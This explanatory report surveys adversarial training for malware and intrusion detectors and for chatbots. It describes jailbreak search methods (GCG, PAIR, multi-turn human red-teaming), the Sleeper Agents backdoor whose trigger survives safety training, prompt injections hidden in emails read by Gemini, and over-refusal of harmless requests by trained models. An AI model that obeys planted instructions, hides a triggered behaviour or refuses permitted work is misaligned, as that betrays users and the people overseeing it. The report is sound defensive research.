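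The tests ran each attack for up to 200 rounds on each of 100 malicious programs that the network had not seen. An attack succeeded if it brought the program's score below the threshold at which the network wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless programs. In the best cases, training on an attack cut that attack's success rate from 90% to 5% for moved code, from 26% to 6% for swapped instructions and from 84% to 30% for appended bytes. (In the detailed results, the lowest rates for the first two are 9% and 7%.) Training on random edits of the same kind was much less effective, as training on random noise had been for Goodfellow and colleagues' digits. Training on randomly moved code reduced the success rate only to 78%, compared with 13% for gradient-guided edits with the same number of rounds.

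A follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), reports how the most robust model from each recipe did against all three attacks. The table shows attack success rates, with the code-moving and byte-appending attacks allowed to enlarge the file by 5%. "Malware detected" is the share of unaltered malware that the network catches when it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless programs.

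| Altered programs in training | Swapped instructions | Moved code | Appended bytes | Malware detected | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | not given |
| Swapped instructions | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Moved code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appended bytes | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
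| Overwritten blocks, program may not run | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

Training on swapped instructions barely helped against the other two attacks. Training on moved code helped against the other two, perhaps because that attack, like byte-appending, inserts runs of bytes chosen to mislead. The network trained on all three attacks resisted each fairly well, but its detection rate for ordinary malware was 5 points lower. Lucas, Pai and colleagues also tested a network trained on all three against other edits, such as renaming sections of the file. It classified 49% of the altered programs correctly, compared with 23% for the original network. This is modest evidence of resistance to unseen attacks, since some of the edits resemble the appended bytes used in training and most occasionally broke the program.

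The last row of the table is surprising because its training examples need not be working programs. For one program per batch, the method finds the parts of the file that most influence the network's output and overwrites them with misleading bytes. Lucas, Lin and colleagues expected this to make the network use larger portions of a file instead of relying on a few bytes. They also randomly blanked out parts of the input and of the network during training, so the invalid programs may not explain all of the improvement. They chose the best of 375 models using the same 100 test programs and attacks that produced its published scores, so those scores are probably somewhat too good. The time saved is too large for this selection to explain.

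### Android apps and the features an attack touches

Bostani and colleagues found something similar with Android apps. Over six months, they trained more than 1,000 detectors on two collections of about 150,000 and 323,000 apps, roughly a tenth of them malicious. They compared linear classifiers, decision trees and neural networks, as well as two sets of yes-or-no features. The larger set had 10,000 features, most of them absent from any one app, and the smaller had 379.

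One neural network used the 10,000 features and was trained on a realistic attack that used full knowledge of the model. The attack could alter half of the malware in the training set. After training, the network's robust accuracy was 63.6% against that attack but 0.3% against a second realistic attack, which used only the detector's outputs. The same kind of network, when trained on feature changes that need not match any real app, reached 59.3% against the first attack and 48.4% against the second.

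With the 379 features, training on the second realistic attack protected neural networks and decision trees against both attacks. In the successful cases that Bostani and colleagues examined, the attack used in training had often altered the same features as the later attack. That would explain why training on a realistic attack can offer little protection. If the attack always makes the same few edits, the detector learns little about any others. Covering a range of attack techniques in training may matter more than ensuring that every example could exist, although valid examples remain essential for testing.

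Training on invalid examples did worsen simple classifiers' performance on unaltered apps. Bostani and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For a linear classifier with 379 features, training on PGD feature changes lowered the score from 71.3 to 51.8, while training on the first realistic attack left it at 70.9. A neural network lost about one point or less with either. Feature attacks also take no more than 0.09 seconds per example, while the realistic ones take over 200. The team cut the realistic attacks to about one second by precomputing how each app edit changes the features, but one pass of training could still take 15 hours.

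### How test results can mislead

A detector may resist an attack well for reasons that have nothing to do with adversarial training. Bostani and colleagues therefore measure how much of the possible improvement the training achieved:

$$R_{\text{rel}}=100\times\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}$$

$R_v$ is the robust accuracy of the ordinary detector, and $R_h$ is that of the adversarially trained one. If training raises one detector's robust accuracy from 10% to 55% and another's from 60% to 80%, both score 50, because each achieved half of the possible improvement. The raw figures still matter when choosing a detector, since attackers evade the first in 45% of cases and the second in 20%.

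An attacker who knows less about a detector can be more dangerous than one with full knowledge. Neural networks trained on PGD feature changes usually resisted the attack that used full knowledge of the detector better than the attack that used only its outputs. The two attacks edit apps in different ways, and the output-only attack's edits were more effective.

Bostani and colleagues recommend fixing the random seed in large studies so that others can repeat a result exactly, but an exact repeat doesn't show that the result would hold with another seed. In their own tests, a decision tree's robust accuracy was 58.1% with a training budget of 50 changed features, 18.8% with 55, and 49.2% with 60. Swings that large are a reason to run several seeds, at least for the settings a team recommends.

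### A third class for altered network traffic

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026), a study of intrusion detectors, adds a different choice, which response to treat as correct. Alatawi used 6.3 million traffic records, 18% of them from attacks such as password guessing or flooding a server. He used eight methods to alter the attack records to fool one neural network, then tried the altered records on fourteen other detectors.

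The ordinary detectors labeled each record normal or attack. The adversarially trained ones had a third label, adversarial, to distinguish altered attack records from unaltered ones. About 14% of their training records had this label. An altered record evaded detection only if the detector labeled it normal.

Adversarial training reduced the average attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.25. Alatawi describes this as a reduction of 44.46%, but the two figures give

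$$\frac{0.56-0.25}{0.56}\approx 55.4\%$$

The stated percentage is close to the share of successful attacks that remained (0.25 of 0.56, or 44.6%), so the calculation may have omitted the final step of subtracting that share from 100%. The abstract also gives the baseline as 0.41, while the main text gives 0.56.

After adversarial training, success rates varied widely around the average. They were 0.03 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.05 for PGD, but 0.44 for ZOO, which estimates gradients from repeated queries. A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack had a rate of 0.39, although it had been one of the two weakest attacks against ordinary detectors. A combination of many adversarially trained decision trees did much better. Seven of the attacks never succeeded against it, and ZOO's success rate was 0.27.

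These results cover only attacks that the detectors had seen. The same eight methods produced the training and test records, and Alatawi did not adapt them to the retrained detectors, so the test was static. The third label also creates a risk that a detector can score well by learning the traces these methods leave, without getting any better at spotting malicious traffic, much as Mądry and colleagues' networks learned to recognise one-step attacks. The traces are evidently recognisable, since a separate classifier could tell with 97% accuracy which method had altered a record.

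Alatawi altered features without checking whether real packets could produce the altered versions, and so calls the results feature-level robustness. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri (2026) likewise treats such changes as evidence of a weakness in the model, not of traffic an attacker could send.

Good results against altered records are weak evidence that a detector will catch new kinds of intrusion. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) measured both on the same data and models, and found that robustness to altered versions of known attacks was 24 to 72 percentage points higher than detection of attack families missing from training. New families can differ much more from known attacks than altered records do, since an altered record stays close to the attack it came from.

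### Why each team chose its own recipe

Much of the variation comes from which attacks each team could practically generate. Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained on weakened attacks because the full ones were too slow, and found that training on even a single round of moving code reduced that attack's success rate from 90% to 30%. Bostani and colleagues chose feature sets for which realistic attacks already existed. Alatawi used a standard software library with common settings so that the eight attacks would be comparable.

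Researchers have not agreed on what share of the training data should be adversarial. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) retrained networks on 20, 100 or 250 altered samples, and for some networks the larger numbers undid part of the gain in robustness. Bostani and colleagues found that a larger share often helped neural networks but made linear classifiers less accurate on unaltered apps. They suggest starting with a small share and raising it while monitoring both robustness and accuracy on unaltered apps.

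Malware also changes over time, so a detector needs regular retraining, and a recipe that takes months of computing is hard to keep up to date. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) adds adversarial training to detectors designed to adapt to such changes. It can compute new feature changes for each batch, but it has to generate altered files in advance, against the undefended detector. Unlike the attacks in Mądry and colleagues' recipe, these files don't change as the detector improves. Whether a file evades detection depends on the alarm threshold, so the attack runs at three thresholds and training uses all the files that got through.

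### What would make two studies comparable

To be comparable, two studies would first need to use the same files with the same labels. Lucas, Lin and colleagues label a program malicious if at least 40 antivirus engines flag it and harmless if none do, and they leave out everything in between. Bostani and colleagues use two collections, in which a program counts as malicious if only 4 or 15 engines flag it, respectively. Leaving out doubtful files makes the task easier, and the 15-engine collection often gave better results than the 4-engine one, although the two also differ in size and age.

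The studies would also have to fix the false alarm rate and use the same valid attacks, with the same budget, number of tries and knowledge of the detector. The choice of detector also matters. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of ten leading antivirus products resisted its altered files, while certain other products missed many of them. Each study should report the undefended detector's robustness and rerun the attacks on the finished detector.

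Finally, some attacks should be kept out of training. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) does this by training on examples from one generator and testing on examples from another, but the detector's developers know both generators. The organiser of a 2019 malware challenge kept the test attacks secret. The winning team reports in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) that it did not know what the attacks were even after the organiser released the correct labels.

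## Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests

An engineer can run an altered malware file to check that it is still malware, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement. One early project on training language models against attacks therefore used a much simpler task.

### An injury filter and a hidden trigger

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, trained a classifier to filter the output of a program that continued stories. Given three sentences of a story and a proposed next sentence, the classifier had to reject the new one if it introduced an injury to any character. The team hoped to build a filter that never let an injury through. They chose this task because non-experts can recognise injuries.

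The team started with about 166,000 labelled examples and attacked the classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, then paraphrased those passages. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier with the added examples. Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

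The training made no measurable difference on ordinary story continuations. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious sentences in a fresh test set.

A few months later, Ziegler, posting on a web forum as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. A colleague using the tool had taken only about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character dies violently, and the final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' examples. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep repeating tricks that worked. He did not think the project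 showed that better-executed adversarial training would fail.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to have hidden harmful behaviours. One model behaved normally until a prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and then behaved harmfully. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such behaviours survived several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

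Adversarial training can make a model with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour look safer than it is. If red-teamers don't know the trigger, they find only prompts that set off the behaviour by mistake. Training on those prompts teaches the model not to react to prompts that resemble the trigger, but it doesn't correct the response to the trigger itself, which never appears in the training examples. Later tests without the trigger then find fewer failures, even though the trigger still works.

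### Searching for attacks in text

Developers need many attacks to train a chatbot, and contractors who spend half an hour on each one are too slow. A program called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) automates the search. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request, then repeatedly swaps tokens in that string to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. But GCG still takes about 20 minutes on a high-end GPU to build one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a standard test for jailbreaks and a training method called R2D2.

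An R2D2 run makes 500 updates to the model's weights and uses eight attacks for each. Building all 4,000 attacks from scratch would take about 55 days on one GPU. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them a little at a time:

1. Draw eight attacks from the pool and improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
2. Update the weights to make a refusal more likely, make the harmful answer less likely, and keep the answers to ordinary questions good.
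3. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

The second step uses the objective Fu and Wang write out, except that the attacked request comes from the pool and need not be the worst possible one. The refusal is the same sentence every time. The whole run took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

The table compares the result with Zephyr 7B, a chatbot built from the same base model without R2D2. The figures are attack success rates.

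| Attack | How it works | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Swaps tokens using gradients (used in training) | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | Also uses gradients | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Fixed set of prompts written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable prompts | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | A language model keeps rewriting the request | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | Similar, but explores several branches of rewrites | 66.5% | 60.8% |

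R2D2 nearly stopped attacks that resemble GCG but did little against those that rephrase the request in ordinary language. Zephyr answered about 65% of undisguised harmful requests and R2D2 cut that to 14.2%, so part of the improvement came from teaching the model to refuse and may have little to do with adversarial training. *HarmBench* concludes that training may need several different kinds of attack.

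### Changing embeddings

Because GCG takes so much computation, researchers turned to attacking a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of gradient search to find a small change to each token's embedding that makes the harmful answer more likely. This takes 20 passes through the network for each example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five GCG steps. The paper also reports that R2D2 takes at least 299 times as much computation over a whole training run. That figure assumes 2,000 updates for R2D2, although *HarmBench* reports 500.

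They tried two objectives. The first, called CAT, is close to R2D2's:

$$-\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid e(x)+\delta)+\log p_\theta(y\mid e(x)+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

As in Fu and Wang's formula, $y$ is the harmful answer, $\tilde y$ is the refusal, and $x'$ and $y'$ are an ordinary question and a good answer. The request's embeddings are $e(x)$, and $\delta$ is the change the attack has found. The middle term differs from R2D2's, which is $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmful answer with probability $p$. When $p$ is 1%, R2D2's term is only 0.01, so training can barely reduce it further. CAT's term is −4.6 at that point and can keep falling without limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues weaken it sharply beyond a cut-off. They also tried R2D2's term with embedding attacks but could not get a model that was both robust and useful.

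The other method, CAPO, gives training a target to aim for:

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid e(x)+\delta)}{p_0(\tilde y\mid e(x))}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid e(x)+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid e(x))}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The probabilities marked $p_0$ come from the original model without an attack. If $\beta$ is 0.25, the target is 2. The ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's should then be $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as high for the trained model under attack as for the original model without one. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, which keeps the model from learning to refuse everything, so CAPO doesn't need a separate set of ordinary questions.

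Neither method trains on text attacks, so every test with real prompts uses unfamiliar attacks. On Mistral-7B, an open model, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5% but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. CAPO reduced PAIR's to 7.5%. On Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, CAT left PAIR's success rate at 40%, while CAPO reduced the rates for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to zero. Training another model with CAPO's loss but without the embedding attacks gave no robustness, so the robustness came from the attacks.

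Training on embedding attacks can therefore protect against real prompts, including rewritten ones, but how well depends on the loss and the model. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so even an attack that never succeeded could have a true success rate of about 7%.

### Changing internal activations

Latent adversarial training makes the changes deeper in the network, in its activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For a model whose early layers $h$ turn an input into activations and whose later layers $g$ turn these into an answer, the objective is

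$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $y$ is the correct answer. Researchers hope that activations represent concepts more compactly than text does, so that a small change to them can trigger a harmful behaviour even if nobody knows a prompt that would. The drawback is that there may be no real input that produces the changed activations.

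In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested this on images and text. They trained networks on ImageNet photographs at many budgets, and latent training produced all the best combinations of clean accuracy and accuracy under 18 of Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks. Most of the networks trained on ordinary pixel changes became less robust to those attacks.

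Latent training's advantage over embedding training was much smaller on Redwood's injury data. Casper and colleagues tested classifiers on passages that people had written to fool Redwood's classifiers, and found that latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary and robust performance by only 1.1% more than embedding training did. They also found that in some settings, either kind of training made a language model more likely to respond to a planted trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*.

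In those experiments, the attack pushed the model away from the correct answer in any direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead pushed it towards a particular harmful answer:

$$\delta=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y_{\text{harmful}}\big)$$

The model then learns to refuse despite the change. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers spread through the network and combined this with embedding attacks. On Llama 2, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, the combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, because the number of passes doesn't reflect how many a GPU can run at once. The combined method did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure.

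They also trained Llama 3, a newer chatbot with 8 billion parameters. Extra refusal training without any attacks cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding embedding and latent attacks cut it further, to 0.9%. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone, but fell to 3.3% when the attacks were added. The attacks in training therefore mattered more against PAIR's rewritten requests than against GCG.

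Sheshadri and colleagues also report that latent attacks helped remove planted triggers that the trainer did not know, and they suggest this as a solution to the problem in *Sleeper Agents*. Their method still needs a rough description of the harmful behaviour, so a developer who doesn't know what hidden behaviour a model might have could not target the attack.

### People in conversation with the model

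The tests so far mostly used automated attacks that send one prompt at a time. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers to hold conversations with defended versions of Llama 3. For each of 240 harmful requests, a red-teamer had 30 minutes to get a harmful answer. If the attempt succeeded only in part, or a reviewer rejected it, another could start again, up to three people per request. An attack counted only if a human reviewer and a language model both judged it successful.

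One of the four defences was Sheshadri and colleagues' latent adversarial training. Of the other three, RR disrupts the activations behind harmful answers, the commercial model Cygnet cuts off an answer when it detects harmful content, and DeRTa trains a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human conversations |
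|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

Of the four defences, all but DeRTa had looked strong in automated tests. Cygnet's automated figures come from its developers' own tests, which may have used different settings. The team published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts. Nasr and colleagues later found a similar gap when they retested twelve published defences.

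This comparison changed several things at once, because the red-teamers could use many turns, learn from the model's answers and try techniques that the automated attacks lacked. About 92% of the successful attacks on these requests took more than one turn, but Li and colleagues did not test how well the same people would do with only one turn. They also did not report a success rate for people attacking undefended Llama 3, so the results don't show how much protection latent training added. Some red-teamers found this defence among the hardest they had faced, while one thought it only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3.

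Successful attacks on the latent training defence took an average of 17.3 minutes, the longest of the four. For comparison, contractors needed 26 minutes with the tool to find a failure in Redwood's classifier, though on a very different task. Having to spend 17 minutes on an attack may discourage casual misuse, but someone who wants one particular answer can easily spend that long.

### New attacks from old skills

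If human attackers keep inventing new techniques, no training set can cover them all. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that most new jailbreaks combine skills from earlier ones in new ways. They analysed 32 attack papers published over two years, using language models to extract the skills behind each attack. They then compressed these into a dictionary of basic skills with readable descriptions.

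The mathematics behind such a dictionary is to describe an attack skill $a$ as a sum of a few entries $d_k$:

$$a\approx\sum_k c_k d_k, \qquad \text{with most } c_k=0$$

A new skill is mostly a recombination of old ones if a handful of old dictionary entries reproduce it closely. Dabas and colleagues report that the entries worked well for reproducing skills from attacks left out of the dictionary, and that the fit improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills.

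The steady improvement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a larger dictionary's best possible fit cannot be worse than a smaller one's if it includes all the same entries. How close the fit is matters more, as does whether the same dictionary would fit unrelated text almost as well.

Dabas and colleagues' method, adversarial skill compositional training, trains a model on varied combinations of the basic skills instead of copies of individual published attacks. Doubling the number of skills from 20 to 40 raises the number of possible three-skill combinations from 1,140 to 9,880. More examples of the original 20 skills would add no new combinations. They report that the method substantially improved robustness to attacks left out of training, including multi-turn ones, while the model refused few harmless requests. They also found that covering more skills mattered more than adding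 examples.

These results support training on combinations of skills, but they can't show that every future attack will combine known skills. A skill would count as new if a dictionary fixed before its discovery could not reproduce it from a few entries, and if training on combinations of the dictionary's entries did not protect against it. The second condition matters more, because even an old skill in a new combination can defeat a model, as variants of the ring attack defeated KataGo.

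### Refusing harmless requests

A low attack success rate means little if the chatbot also refuses harmless requests, a failure called over-refusal. This matters a great deal because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a chatbot that wrongly refuses 2% of the rest will refuse about 20 harmless requests for every harmful one it receives.

Redwood's four filter classifiers, including the original, all rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, so adversarial training was not the cause. This strictness did little harm because the story program could produce another sentence whenever the filter rejected one, but a chatbot can't replace a user's question.

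Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests, such as one to tell a story, in the same commanding style as the harmful requests in *HarmBench*. Zephyr answered all 40, but the R2D2 model answered only 17. R2D2 often answered politely rephrased requests, even harmful ones. It had evidently learned to refuse the commanding style as well as harmful content.

Common benchmarks had not revealed this problem. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 61.7%, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%. Evaluators usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that show a model where the user's turn begins and ends. The harmful requests in the safety test included these markers, so the two tests measured the model in different modes. Users always get the mode with the markers, so both tests should use it.

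Embedding attacks reduced over-refusal, but not on every model. Zephyr answered 39 of the 40 harmless requests after training with CAT and 29 after training with CAPO. Phi-3-mini answered 26 after CAT and 36 after CAPO. CAPO also protected Phi-3-mini better than CAT did against rewritten requests, so over-refusal does not always rise with robustness.

R2D2 does not always cause severe over-refusal either. When Sheshadri and colleagues applied it to Llama 2, the model still answered 93.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, compared with 97.6% before training. With their combined embedding and latent training, it answered 96.2%. They counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, while Xhonneux and colleagues checked by hand, but this difference in method is unlikely to explain the large gap from the Zephyr result.

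Tests that use single questions may also miss over-refusal that appears later in a conversation. Li and colleagues' red-teamers reported that the model with latent training sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after it had refused a harmful one. One red-teamer thought all the defended models were too restrictive to be worth using.

### Released models in 2026

Companies rarely publish how a chatbot performs without adversarial training, so tests of released models measure the combined effect of all their safety training. In a 2026 study, the technology company Cisco tested 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. According to SC Media, a security news site, the study used 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 prompts. SC Media calls the attacks prompt injection, but most seem to be what this report calls jailbreaks.

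Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. The conversations averaged about 4.8 prompts, so an attacker had more chances to succeed. The last column of the table shows the success rate a conversation would have if each of its prompts were an independent attempt, as likely to succeed as a single prompt.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | 4.8 independent attempts |
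|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% | 86% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

Repeated attempts alone could explain the whole difference for Claude and Grok. GPT-5.4 did about twice as badly in conversations as this calculation predicts, which suggests that building up a request gradually also helped attackers. Amazon's Nova Micro did far better in conversations than on single prompts, so the two tests must have differed in more than the number of attempts. The last column is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and conversation lengths may have differed between models.

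The figures also can't show which company has the best adversarial training. When Cisco turned on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, the success rate of attacks in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. A difference that large between two modes of one model could easily hide the effect of a training recipe.

The measured attack success rate also depends on how answers are judged. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven small open models with two automated judges. One counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, and the other was a language model that assessed the answer's content. For Llama 3.1, the attack success rate was 40.8% with the first judge and 18.4% with the second. Part of the gap arose because the phrase list used straight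 apostrophes and so missed refusals written with curly ones. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked either judge against human labels.

Cisco concluded that companies can't rely on the model alone to withstand repeated attempts. It recommends adding monitoring and filters around the model. It also recommends holding a new model back for human review if the success rate of attacks is more than 15 percentage points higher in conversations than with single prompts. Eight of the 15 models exceeded that limit.

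## Gemini trained to ignore planted instructions

A prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, can come from anyone able to put text where a user's AI agent will read it. This matters a great deal to Google because its Gemini language models work with people's email, documents and calendars. *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, trained Gemini 2.5 against such attacks. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails, and one of them contains hidden instructions to share private data.

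### The training recipe

The lab first tested defences that leave the model itself unchanged. One of them, spotlighting, marks retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Another, self-reflection, asks the model to check its own response. Others reword the retrieved text or use a separate classifier to look for attacks. These defences did well against simple attacks, but spotlighting and self-reflection became much less effective once an automated attacker could adapt to them. The lab therefore also trained the model, a step it calls model hardening:

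1. Write varied, realistic scenarios in which Gemini uses tools for a user and reads material that an outsider could have written.
2. Attack Gemini in these scenarios with three automated methods, which look for injections that make it give away sensitive information.
3. Pair each attacked scenario with a corrected response, which completes the user's task and ignores the injection.
4. Filter the examples. A "corrected" response that still leaked something would teach the model the wrong behaviour.
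5. Train first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the corrected responses. Then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In symbols, the supervised step amounts to

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,d,a)}\big[\log p_\theta(y^{*}\mid u,\; d\oplus a)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the user's request, $d$ is the material the agent retrieves, $a$ is the injection, $d\oplus a$ is $d$ with the injection planted in it, and $y^{*}$ is the corrected response, which depends on $u$ and $d$ but not on $a$. For example, a summary of an inbox should be the same whether or not one of the emails contains an attack.

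The team left a calendar tool out of the training scenarios to test whether the training carried over to a tool it had not covered.

### Old attacks and adaptive attacks

The table shows attack success rates for Gemini 2.0 and for Gemini 2.5, which had received the new training.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,799 prompts built against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| One adaptive method, on the calendar tool | 100% | 94.6% |
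| With a warning added to the prompt | 10.8% | 6.2% |

On the first test, the number of successful attacks fell from about 1,655 to about 324. This static test favoured the newer model because the prompts had been tuned to Gemini 2.0's weaknesses. Some would probably have failed against any other model, even one not trained to resist injections.

The two models also differ in much more than this training. The right comparison would be with a copy of Gemini 2.5 trained without it. If that copy had followed half of the old injections, the training would account for a drop of 32 percentage points instead of 74. The 74-point drop could also understate the training's effect, since a more capable model may be better at following instructions, including planted ones.

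In the second test, the attacker could adapt to Gemini 2.5, and the improvement almost disappeared. Attack success fell by about 47% on average across the adaptive tests, but the reduction for this method on the calendar tool was only about a ninth of that. Attackers can choose the method that works best, so anyone who connects a calendar to the agent can learn more from the worst result than from the average.

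The calendar test used a new tool but the same attack methods that had produced the training data. It therefore measures how well Gemini 2.5 resists a fresh search with those methods in a new setting, not how it would handle a technique missing from its training. One of the methods still succeeded 94.6% of the time, which is discouraging because the training might be expected to help most against familiar methods. The team concluded that it could not quantify the protection against unknown attacks.

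The attacker could need much more effort even though the success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%. Suppose each independent attempt succeeds 10% of the time against one model and 0.5% of the time against another. After 600 attempts, the attacker's chance of having succeeded is almost 100% against the first model and about 95% against the second, so both final success rates are high even though the second model takes twenty times as many attempts on average.

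Google DeepMind says it aims to make attacks harder and more costly, and accepts that no model is completely immune. The number of attempts or the amount of computation an attacker needs for a first success would be a better measure of progress towards that goal. Redwood's team measured something similar when it recorded how long contractors took to fool its injury classifier.

### A warning in the prompt

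The last row of the table shows the training combined with a simple defence, a warning in the prompt. With the warning, attacks succeeded in 10.8% of cases on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5, a drop of about two fifths. The comparison is again between two different models, so the training may not account for the whole drop.

A developer can add a warning in minutes without retraining the model, so it makes sense to use both the warning and adversarial training. But the low rates don't justify relying on a warning alone. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, a later account of the company's product defences, states that system prompts alone cannot solve prompt injection.

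The team found that the training did not harm Gemini's general ability, but tests of general ability can miss narrower problems. Users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a colleague's email. A model that had learned to ignore every instruction in retrieved text would fail at this but could still do well on science questions. R2D2 similarly kept its score on a general knowledge test while refusing many harmless requests. A better check is benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it, measured on a set that includes tasks requiring it to follow instructions it has read.

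### Retraining as new attacks appear

Google now treats the training as a continuing process. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains how the company's security team handles new attacks on Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs. The team collects attacks from human red-teamers, automated red-teaming, outside researchers who report weaknesses for a reward, and other people's publications. It reproduces each attack, checks whether it duplicates an earlier one, and records its technique and impact in a catalogue.

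A program called Simula then generates variants of the catalogued attacks. The team uses them to retrain the classifiers that screen incoming material, to improve the instructions for defences based on language models, and to harden Gemini itself. Gavish reports that this workflow increased synthetic data generation by 75%.

Generating variants adds examples and may help the model recognise an attack that someone has reworded or moved to another kind of document. New techniques have to come mainly from the four sources, so the range of techniques in the training data depends on how inventive the red-teamers and outside researchers are. (OpenAI instead uses self-play, which trains an attacking model and its defenders together.) Like Gemini's developers, KataGo's had added examples of known attacks to the training data, and new attackers kept finding variants of the ring that the program misjudged.

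Google's validation data has a related limit. The team splits the synthetic attacks into training and validation sets, so the validation examples are new to the model. But if both sets contain variants of the same catalogued attacks, a good result shows resistance to further variants and is little evidence that the model would resist a new technique. The team could address this by reserving every variant of some attacks for validation.

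To measure a change to a defence, the team simulates attacks on several Workspace apps with the defence on and then off. This test is better designed than the comparison between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 because everything else stays the same, so any difference comes from the defence. Gavish states that hardening has reduced attack success without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but gives no success rates.

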